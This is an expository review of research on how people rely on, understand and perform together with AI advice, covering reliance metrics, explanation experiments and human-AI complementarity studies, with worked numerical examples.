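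*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors from random ones. Systematic errors follow a pattern that people can learn, such as a classifier's tendency to fail on blurred photographs. Random errors have no pattern, so nobody can detect them. When all of a system's errors are random, people do best to follow it every time if it is more accurate than they are, and never if it is less accurate.

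Wang and colleagues (2008) held that if an automated system is right 99 per cent of the time and a person 50 per cent, it is appropriate for the person to always rely on the system. A person who does this will occasionally accept a wrong answer, and researchers who judge each decision by its outcome will count this as over-reliance, even though the person could not have done better with what they knew. When errors are systematic, people can do better by judging case by case, and Schemmer and colleagues limit their measure to such tasks.

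Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. They found three different views of how to count it:

- The traditional view, in 10 studies, looks at the advice and the final decision. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.
- The appropriateness view, also in 10 studies, comes from Schemmer and colleagues. It requires people to answer before they see the advice, and counts only the cases in which their first answer differs from it.
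- The dominance view, in two studies, comes from Cabitza and colleagues. It asks whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases of agreement because these don't show whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgement. They also see an ethical difference between a doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis because of an AI system's advice and one who would have been wrong anyway. The traditional view counts both as over-reliance.

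From the remaining cases they calculate two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the system's answer, out of those where only the system was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where only the person was right:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where only the system was right

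relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / cases where only the person was right

### One set of decisions, several results

Suppose a nurse looks at photographs of 100 moles and decides, yes or no, whether each patient should see a specialist. The nurse answers, sees an AI system's answer, and can then change their own. The nurse's first answer and the AI's answer are both right in 50 cases, only the nurse's is right in 10, only the AI's is right in 30, and neither is right in 10. The nurse switches to the AI's answer in 18 of the 30 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own in 6 of the 10 where only the nurse is right. The nurse never changes an answer that matches the AI's.

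| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
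| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

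The names alone could cause confusion. In the dominance view, "over-reliance" can be beneficial, because the term covers any switch to the AI's answer.

The nurse's final decisions are right in 50 + 6 + 18 = 74 cases. Relative AI reliance is 18/30 = .60, and relative self-reliance is 6/10 = .60.

The nurse accepted the AI's answer in 14 of the 20 cases where it was wrong and rejected it in 12 of the 80 cases where it was right. The traditional count therefore puts over-reliance at 70 per cent and under-reliance at 15 per cent, which suggests that the nurse's main fault is accepting bad advice. But in 10 of those 14 cases the nurse had already given the same wrong answer, so the AI did not cause those errors.

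An appendix by Raees and Papangelis gives formulas that lead to the opposite conclusion. It defines over-reliance as the number of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by all initial disagreements, which gives 4/40, or 10 per cent. Under-reliance has the same denominator and comes to 12/40, or 30 per cent, so the nurse's main fault now appears to be rejecting good advice. Two researchers could report these different results from the same data, both using the terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance".

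The two ratios are more informative, but they also need interpretation. It helps to compare the nurse with people who handle the 40 disagreements differently:

| What the person does in disagreements | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Switches at random in 55 per cent of them | .55 | .45 | 71 (on average) |
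| Decides as the nurse did | .60 | .60 | 74 |
| Always switches | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Switches only when the AI is right | 1 | 1 | 90 |

The nurse switched in 22 of the 40 disagreements, or 55 per cent. The nurse's ratios add up to 1.2, compared with an average of 1 for someone who switched equally often but at random. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that the nurse has some ability to tell good advice from bad. But the nurse would have made more correct decisions by accepting all the AI's advice.

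Whether the nurse should accept all of the AI's answers depends on the goal. Doing so would be better for patients than what the nurse does now, but the nurse would also accept the AI's wrong answer in all 10 cases where only the nurse was right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore treat the two ratios as a measurement and let others decide what levels are high enough for legal, ethical or practical purposes.

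In this example, the number of correct decisions is:

50 + 30 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance

Relative AI reliance affects the number of correct decisions three times as much as relative self-reliance, because the AI is right in three times as many disagreements as the nurse. A change that makes the nurse more willing to switch can improve the results without helping them judge the advice. If an explanation raised relative AI reliance from .60 to .70 and lowered relative self-reliance from .60 to .50, the nurse would make 76 correct decisions instead of 74, but the two ratios would still add up to 1.2.

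Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice down. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

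Raees and Papangelis found mixed results for attempts to improve appropriate reliance. Seven studies reported a positive effect, five a negative one, and six no clear effect. Methods that made people think before accepting advice tended to help, while several common kinds of explanation made no difference. Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers counted.

The evidence also comes mostly from people with little at stake. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, usually paid online workers, and seven used simulated AI. An experienced nurse may be better at spotting the AI's mistakes than an online worker who has never examined a mole, or more reluctant to give up their own judgement.

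### Separating how much people rely from when they rely

The nurse scores 74 and the AI alone would score 80, which suggests that the nurse should follow the AI more. But by the traditional count, the nurse errs mostly by accepting wrong advice, which suggests following it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed this contradiction in published experiments. They argue that it arises because the usual definition does not separate how often people follow the system from whether they choose the right cases to follow it in.

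They call the switch fraction a person's reliance level, and the nurse's is .55. They then compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the more likely one.

For now, suppose that the rational decision-maker can tell who is right in every disagreement. The comparison then needs four numbers:

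- Always following whichever party is better on average gives the baseline. Here that party is the AI, so the baseline is 80.
- Following the AI in exactly the 30 disagreements where it is right gives the benchmark, which is 90.
- A rational decision-maker who had to switch exactly as often as the nurse would use all 22 switches in cases where the AI is right. This gives 50 + 22 + 10 = 82.
- The nurse's actual score is 74.

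The nurse falls 16 short of the benchmark. Half of this shortfall, from 90 to 82, is what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, because it comes from switching too seldom. The other half, from 82 to 74, is discrimination loss, because it comes from switching in the wrong cases. They divide each by the distance between baseline and benchmark:

reliance loss = (90 − 82) / (90 − 80) = 0.8

discrimination loss = (82 − 74) / (90 − 80) = 0.8

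The ideal reliance level is 30/40, or .75, so by this definition the nurse under-relies on the AI. The nurse would benefit equally from being told to follow it more often and from learning to recognise when it is right.

A benchmark of 90 assumes, generously, that the photographs contain enough information to settle every disagreement. Suppose the only useful clue is whether a photograph is clear, and the AI is right in 27 of the 29 disagreements over clear photographs but only 3 of the 11 over blurred ones. Then the best strategy is to follow the AI on clear photographs and the nurse on blurred ones, which gives 50 + 27 + 8 = 85. With only 22 switches, the best score would be about 79. The nurse's shortfall is now 11, of which about 6 is reliance loss and 5 is discrimination loss. If there were no useful clues, the best strategy would be to follow the AI every time, and the benchmark would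 equal the baseline.

In a real experiment, nobody knows exactly which clues the cases contain, so Guo and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits on how well the rational decision-maker could do. For the upper limit, they assume it knew the experiment's results in advance. For the lower limit, they group similar cases, learn the best choice for each group, and test those choices on cases they had set aside. Their main results use the upper limit, but they report that the lower one supports the same conclusions.

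Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A warning to trust the AI less would therefore hardly have helped, but information about which questions it tends to get wrong might have.

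In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, by contrast, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. The experiment could show whether people learned to follow the AI, but was a poor test of whether person and AI could do better together than either alone.

People in that experiment did better when they saw the AI's overall accuracy than when they saw highlighted words from the review. Guo and colleagues attribute this to lower discrimination loss, which is surprising because the accuracy figure is the same for every review and so cannot by itself show which answers are wrong. Perhaps knowing the figure helped people judge when they were confident enough to overrule the AI.

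Guo and colleagues also measure how much each mistake worsens the results. If a person and an AI are almost equally likely to be right, it hardly matters whose answer the person follows. A reliance level far from the ideal may then not worsen the results at all, even though researchers who looked only at that level would see a serious problem.

The method treats every decision as a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it does not suit estimates such as house prices, where people often settle on a figure in between. It also requires people to give an answer before seeing the AI's, which may change how they behave. In a third experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, reliance loss was lower for people who made their own prediction first. An experiment that always asks for a first answer may therefore make reliance look more appropriate than it would be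 in ordinary use.

### What these scores leave out of trust

A person can score low on appropriate reliance and still trust the system appropriately. Guo and colleagues note that discrimination loss can come from misjudging how likely the AI is to be right or from misjudging oneself. A nurse may know exactly how good the AI is at assessing moles and still reject its advice too often because they overestimate their own skill. An explanation of the AI would not correct this mistake, but feedback on the nurse's own record might.

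People may also trust an AI system to do things that a record of correct decisions can't show. Patients may trust the clinic's AI to keep their photographs private or to work equally well on all skin colours. The nurse could achieve perfect ratios with a system that did neither, because privacy doesn't affect which answers are right, and a few dozen disagreements may include very few patients with dark skin.

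A high score also does not show that the nurse trusts the AI at all. The nurse could send every disputed photograph to a specialist and adopt the specialist's answer. If the specialist were always right, both ratios would be 1 and 90 of the 100 decisions would be correct, but the nurse would never have relied on the AI to settle a disagreement.

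## Understanding of the system as a substitute measure

Researchers who find appropriate trust hard to measure could test people's understanding of the system instead, because such tests can have right answers. However, people can understand a system in one sense but not another, and they often think they understand it when they don't.

### Knowing how a system behaves and knowing how it works

Understanding a system can mean knowing how it behaves or knowing how it works, and a person can have one kind of understanding without the other. A driver may know that an autopilot brakes late on wet roads without knowing why, while an engineer who knows the autopilot's software in detail may be unable to say what it will do on a wet road.

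People easily mistake knowing how to use a system for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Someone who can operate the speaker may therefore say they understand how it works, because they have answered an easier question than the one the researcher meant.

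Knowing how a system behaves matters most directly when deciding whether to accept its output. Knowing how it works helps if it lets a person predict behaviour they have not yet seen. For instance, the analyst who learned that a program relied on tailgates could predict that it would fail on trucks with side doors before any had come up.

### Feeling that one understands

Researchers can ask people how well they understand a system, or they can test that understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies of explanations. Twenty-two asked people how well they understood the system and 25 tested them, but only nine did both. Explanations made people feel they understood the system better, but had mixed effects on their test results.

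Psychologists had already found that people overrate their understanding of household objects. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations for four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

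People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the objects, by about half a standard deviation in two of the studies. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One possible explanation is that people know in general terms what a mechanism does and mistake this for being able to explain it in detail.

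Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who saw explanations of an AI system (*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, 2021). Participants played private lenders and saw a program's estimate of the risk that each applicant would default on a loan. The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used method that calculates how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered the estimate relative to the average. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points from an average of 32 per cent.

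Forty participants worked under a researcher's supervision, and 107 worked alone online. They rated their understanding several times on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the facts the program used.

| When participants rated their understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing estimates without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
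| After writing down how the program made its estimates | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test, before seeing their marks | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their marks | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants predicted which of five ranges the program's estimate would fall into, and in the other two, they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest estimate. Supervised participants got 2.85 questions right on average and online participants got 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. After seeing their marks, the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before they saw any explanations.

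The marks suggest that people's ratings were too high, but they don't show whether the explanations raised or lowered the average score, because nobody took the test without having seen explanations. The online results also differ from the classic illusion, because writing an explanation barely changed people's ratings. The ratings changed substantially only after people got their marks, and someone who has just learned that they got five of eight questions wrong has an obvious reason to feel less confident.

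Two people who give the same rating of how well they understand a system may understand it to quite different degrees, because some people overrate themselves more than others. In a study of 255 students' understanding of historical events, Gaviria and Corredor found that those who reasoned more analytically overrated their understanding less.

### How to test understanding

Researchers test understanding in several ways. The examples here concern a bank's program that approves loan applicants if it predicts they will repay.

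| Test | What the participant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation task | Predicts the system's output for a new case | Will the program approve this applicant? |
| Counterfactual simulation | Sees a case and the system's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of the case | The program refused her. Would it approve her if she had no other debts? |
| Error prediction | Predicts whether the system's output will be right | Will the program be right about this applicant, who is self-employed? |
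| Comprehension quiz | Answers factual questions about the system | Does the program take account of an applicant's age? |

In a simulation task, participants usually study some examples of the system's outputs first. One group sees only the examples, and another sees the same examples with explanations. Both groups then predict the outputs for new cases. The effect of the explanations is the difference in accuracy:

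gain = prediction accuracy with explanations − prediction accuracy without explanations

If one group predicts 62 per cent of a system's outputs correctly without explanations and another predicts 70 per cent correctly with them, the gain is 8 percentage points. The gain can be negative, for example when an explanation leads people to expect behaviour that the system does not show. Both groups need to see the same examples, because people can learn a lot about a system from examples alone.

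Researchers must not show participants an explanation of the case whose output they are predicting, since many explanations give the output away. Counterfactual simulation avoids this problem because participants see an explanation of the original case and then predict the output for a changed version of it. It also tests more specifically whether they know which facts caused the original output. A person may correctly predict that the program will refuse an applicant and still be wrong about which fact caused the refusal.

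People can be good at predicting a system's errors for two reasons. Some can predict the system's output and also know the right answer, so they notice when the two differ. Others know neither, but have learned that the system often fails on a certain kind of case, such as blurred photographs.

Quizzes are the most direct test of whether people know how a system works, but they may show only that someone has read the instructions. They also require the researcher to know the correct answer, which is easy for a formula with eight terms but hard for a large neural network.

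### Scoring well without understanding

A person can score well on a simulation task without understanding the system. Suppose a spam filter labels 80 of 100 emails correctly, and Maria, who has never used the filter, can always tell spam from ordinary email. If she predicts that the filter will label every email correctly, 80 of her 100 predictions will be right.

An explanation can also produce a false gain. Let *c* be the share of emails the filter labels correctly and *q* the share that a participant would label correctly alone. If the participant simply predicts that the filter will agree with them, and their mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, then:

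prediction accuracy = *cq* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)

The first term covers the emails that the participant and the filter both label correctly, and the second covers those that both label incorrectly. With *c* = .8, a participant who is right about 70 per cent of emails predicts the filter's labels with 62 per cent accuracy. If an explanation points out suspicious phrases and the participant is now right about 90 per cent of emails, their prediction accuracy rises by 12 points to 74 per cent, entirely because they have learned about spam.

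The remedy is to balance the cases so that the filter is right on exactly half of them. With *c* = .5, the formula gives Maria 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss, whatever the value of *q*.

However, a user who knows only that the filter is right four times in five gets no credit for that knowledge in a balanced test, even though it is important for judging how far to trust the filter.

### Which explanations help people predict a system

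In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed an experiment to avoid these problems. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Of the two AI systems in the experiment, one classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

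In the simulation task, participants studied 16 examples with the right answers and the system's outputs, then predicted the outputs for up to 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and its output and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one. The researchers balanced the cases by whether the system's output was correct, and half of the altered versions received the same output as the original.

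Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME approximates the system's behaviour near one case with a simple sum, and shows how much a few words or facts count for or against the output.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the output very likely to stay the same.
- Prototype shows the most similar stored example, using a network built to classify cases by such comparisons.
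- Decision boundary shows a series of small changes that would reverse the output.
- Composite combines the other four.

The results show the gain in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test. Both groupings use the same predictions.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3* | 5.7 | 5.3 |
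| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two gains marked with an asterisk were statistically significant. If the explanations were useless, twenty comparisons would still produce about one such result by chance, so these two are weak evidence. The experiment could also have missed useful gains, because the margins of error ranged from about 8 to 13 points.

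The average gain across the five methods was about 6 points in the counterfactual test and close to zero in the simulation task. Memory may explain the difference, since participants could look at the explanations during the counterfactual test but had to remember what they had learned in the simulation task, which some found difficult. Practice may also have helped, because everyone saw the cases twice and no group had a second attempt without explanations.

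One altered review shows how an explanation can help in predicting the system's output. The system had classed the original as positive, although it said that the film "pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". LIME listed "funny" and "moment" as the main favourable words, and both stayed in the altered version. The output remained positive, and correct predictions rose from three out of six to five out of six with LIME or Prototype explanations.

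In another case, Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" was sufficient for a positive output. The altered review replaced that word with "teary". Participants needed to know whether the output depended on "bittersweet", but the rule covered only reviews that contained it.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had produced its output. LIME and Composite received the highest ratings, although Composite did not clearly improve predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. The figures for income records were similar. The experiment found no evidence that ratings were related to accuracy, though they may be.

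### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that people who could predict a model's output well were no better at using the model. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

The model was a simple formula that added up amounts for an apartment's features, including $350,000 for each bathroom. Some participants saw a version with two features and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the predictions were nearly always the same, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

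For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The first ten apartments were ordinary. The last was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model greatly overvalued it because the model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the formula with two features predicted the model's behaviour best, and those who saw the formula with eight features predicted it worst, even compared with people who saw no formula.

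Better prediction did not lead to better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, people with the simple, visible formula stayed no closer to the model's predictions than people with eight features and no formula, although following the model exactly would have improved their estimates. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who did not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and apartment prices scaled down to a tenth, produced the same results.

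Attention seems to explain part of this. Perhaps people working through the formula stopped paying attention to the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and those who later saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than those who saw one in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing a formula almost disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments.

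The participants were online workers paid a flat fee, who lost nothing by overvaluing an apartment, and real buyers might be more careful. But the experiments show that people may score higher on a test of predicting a model when it is presented in a way that makes them worse at catching its largest mistakes.

### When a language model explains itself

A formula with two features is easy to describe accurately, but a language model may explain its answer with good reasons that had no part in producing it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how closely it reflects what the model did, plausibility is how coherent and understandable it seems to people, and utility is whether it helps them do what they want.

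Counterfactual simulation can reveal when an explanation is plausible but not faithful. The tenant's chatbot said that the landlord could not keep the deposit because the inspection report listed no damage. If that reason was decisive, the answer should change when the report lists a broken window. A researcher can ask people to predict the new answer, with and without seeing the chatbot's reason, and then run the chatbot on the edited report. If it still says that the landlord cannot keep the deposit, people who believed its reason will have predicted wrongly. The explanation may have made them feel that they understand the chatbot better while making their predictions less accurate.

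Testing many explanations on people is expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four language models predict how other AI systems would classify texts such as professional biographies and film reviews. The predictors received highlighted words, descriptions of the concepts a system had learned, or reasons written by a small language model.

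Explanations helped three of the four predictors, but the gains were small compared with the variation between settings. The fourth did worse with explanations. The clearest gains came on texts with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictors did worse without explanations.

The experiment also showed a limit of balancing. The systems were right in half of the cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent. But on several sets of texts, predictors that had seen only the task and the names of the categories scored above 70 per cent. To score 70 out of 100, a predictor must match at least 20 of a system's 50 errors. It can do this without knowing anything about the system if both misread the same texts. The formula for Maria's score assumed that her mistakes were unrelated to the filter's, and that assumption fails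 here. People might also share an AI system's mistakes, for example by reading a sarcastic review as praise.

One remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that a predictor has to learn from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing which category, such as "surgeon", each label stands for. They made up an explanation that did only this. It contained no information about how the system classified texts, but it outscored every real concept-based explanation.

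These results are only indirect evidence about whether people can learn from a chatbot's account of itself. The predictors were language models, which may ignore explanations that people would use, or use ones that people would find unreadable. The written reasons also did not come from the systems they described. But an experiment with people would need to avoid the same problems, for instance by including a group that sees only the task and the names of the categories.

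### From understanding to appropriate trust

Understanding a system may give someone good reason to distrust it. A buyer who learns that the apartment model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms there are, should trust its prices less for unusual apartments.

Even perfect understanding of a system's behaviour does not ensure appropriate trust. A visitor who has memorised a model's formula for pricing New York apartments, and knows nothing about prices there, can predict every output but cannot tell which are wrong. Deciding how far to trust the model also takes some knowledge of apartments, or at least of where the model tends to fail. Predicting a model's errors therefore comes closer to appropriate trust than predicting its outputs (simulation) does.

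People can also trust a system appropriately without understanding how it works. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually come to trust the device. If the pacemaker is reliable, their trust is appropriate, even though they would fail any quiz about its circuits. They would also do badly on a balanced test of when it fails, because they have learned only that it almost never fails.

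### Whether running a system is enough

Shen argues from such cases that interpretability, the ability to see how a system reaches its outputs, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Being able to run the system at will is both. The argument defines trustworthiness as the probability that a system will keep a particular contract, given the evidence about its behaviour:

1. An AI system is a tool that turns inputs into outputs. Given the same input, including any random numbers it uses, it always produces the same output.
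2. Trust in a tool therefore concerns only how it behaves on the tasks and data that matter to the user.
3. Someone who can run the system on any task and data can test that behaviour directly.
4. So running it at will is sufficient, and seeing inside it is not necessary.
5. Seeing inside is not sufficient for complicated systems, because inspection alone misses too much. Programmers test their code even after reading it carefully, and regulators require trials of drugs however good the theory behind them.
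6. So for many real problems, someone has to run the system.

The conclusion applies to evaluating a system, not to having an attitude towards it. Pacemaker patients trust their devices even though they cannot run them on any heartbeat they choose. They rely on their own experience and on tests by other people. The argument also does not cover every definition of trust, since Shen sets aside benevolence and integrity as inapplicable to tools.

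The third step is the most doubtful. Free access lets people run a system on any data they have, but they may not have data from the conditions in which they will use it. Shen gives the example of early medical systems that developers tested on patients from one hospital and wrongly expected to work at another. To learn how such a system will do on their own patients, a doctor at the second hospital needs records from that hospital, with correct diagnoses, because running the system on the first hospital's records won't show this.

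Knowing how a system works can help when such data are missing. Shen describes an image classifier that identified chocolate sauce by looking for spoons. Suppose it is tested on 500 photographs of sauce, 490 of which include a spoon, and 500 photographs without sauce, 10 of which include a spoon. A classifier that looks only for spoons is right about 980 of the 1,000. In a restaurant where half of the photographs of each kind include a spoon, it is right only half the time. The restaurant could learn of this problem from an explanation that highlighted the spoons, but not from the good test result.

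Shen accepts that explanations can make up for a shortage of data and can help when users have not specified exactly what they want from a system. Shen recommends instead testing systems on data unlike their training data, drawing cautious conclusions, and telling users how a system behaves in terms they can understand. But testers have to think of which unusual cases to try, such as a photograph of sauce without a spoon, and an explanation may give them the idea.

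The explanation may also be wrong. A method may highlight the spoon when the classifier responds to the bowl. The restaurant can test this by running the classifier on a photo of a spoon on an empty table.

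## Joint performance of person and system as a substitute measure

A person can predict a system's output well and still make poor decisions with it, as did some of the people who saw the formula for pricing apartments. Researchers can instead measure joint performance, such as the share of patients a doctor diagnoses correctly with a program's help. This measure takes no questionnaire and, unlike the ratios for appropriate reliance, doesn't require people to answer before they see the advice.

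A joint score means little unless researchers also measure how well the person and the system each perform alone, as Davis and colleagues recommend.

### Four conditions

A full experiment produces four scores on the same cases:

- *P*: the person alone
- *S*: the system alone
- *T*: the two together, with the person seeing the system's advice
- *E*: the two together, with the person also seeing an explanation of the advice

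Only three of these need participants, because researchers can get *S* by running the system. Performance is complementary if the person and system do better together than either does alone:

*T* > max(*P*, *S*)

In one task from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people decided whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone got 82 per cent right, and the AI alone got 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answers and how confident it was in each got 89 per cent right, and those who also saw an explanation got 88 per cent.

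| Difference | Question it answers | Beer reviews (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| *T* − *P* | Does the system help the person? | +7 |
| *T* − *S* | Does the person improve on the system? | +5 |
| *T* − max(*P*, *S*) | Is performance complementary? | +5 |
| *E* − *T* | What does the explanation add? | −1 (not significant) |

Researchers can easily overestimate the effect of an explanation if they leave out some of the conditions. If they compare only people who receive both advice and an explanation (*E*) with people working alone (*P*), they measure the combined effect of the advice and the explanation, and the advice may account for all of it.

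Several earlier studies had concluded that explanations improved people's decisions, but Bansal and colleagues found that the system would have done better without the people:

| Task | Person alone | System alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting whether someone has a high income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

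The comparison also works for estimates, where people can settle on an answer that neither they nor the system first gave. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementary performance in terms of errors, which covers such cases. Suppose a house is worth £240,000, a buyer values it at £200,000 and a program values it at £300,000. If the buyer settles on the average of £250,000, the estimate is off by £10,000, compared with £40,000 for the buyer's first estimate and £60,000 for the program's.

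### An experiment with room for improvement

When a system is much better than its users, they have few chances to correct it. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which their AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging 50 beer reviews, judging 50 book reviews, and answering 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the test questions. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and a larger one if they judged more than 90 per cent of the reviews correctly, which they could not do by copying the AI.

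Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation of that answer, or of the two most likely answers. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either influential words or a phrase that an expert had chosen. For test questions, it was a short argument written by an expert. A further version, which Bansal and colleagues called adaptive, explained the AI's second choice only when the AI was unsure of its first.

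Performance was complementary in all three tasks, but no kind of explanation improved it significantly over showing the AI's confidence. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have detected a fairly small benefit. A rough calculation from the published averages for beer reviews puts the effect of explaining the AI's answer between a loss of 2.5 points and a gain of 0.5 points.

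The overall scores hid two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. This tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and test questions it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5 per cent better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and become wary of it. In a sample of participants' written comments, 30 per cent of those who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 per cent of those who answered test questions. So explanations do not always make people accept wrong advice, and whether they do may depend on how easily people can spot a mistake.

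Participants' opinions of the AI's help were again a poor guide to their accuracy. Among those who judged beer reviews, 70 per cent of the people shown adaptive explanations written by an expert said the help was useful, compared with 57 per cent of those shown only the AI's confidence. The group shown explanations was not significantly more accurate.

### What many experiments show together

One experiment covers only a few tasks and systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

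To compare results measured in different units, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On the beer reviews, for example, the AI's advice raised average accuracy by 7 points and the standard deviation was also about 7 points, so *g* is about 1. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

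| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both together against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Both together against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

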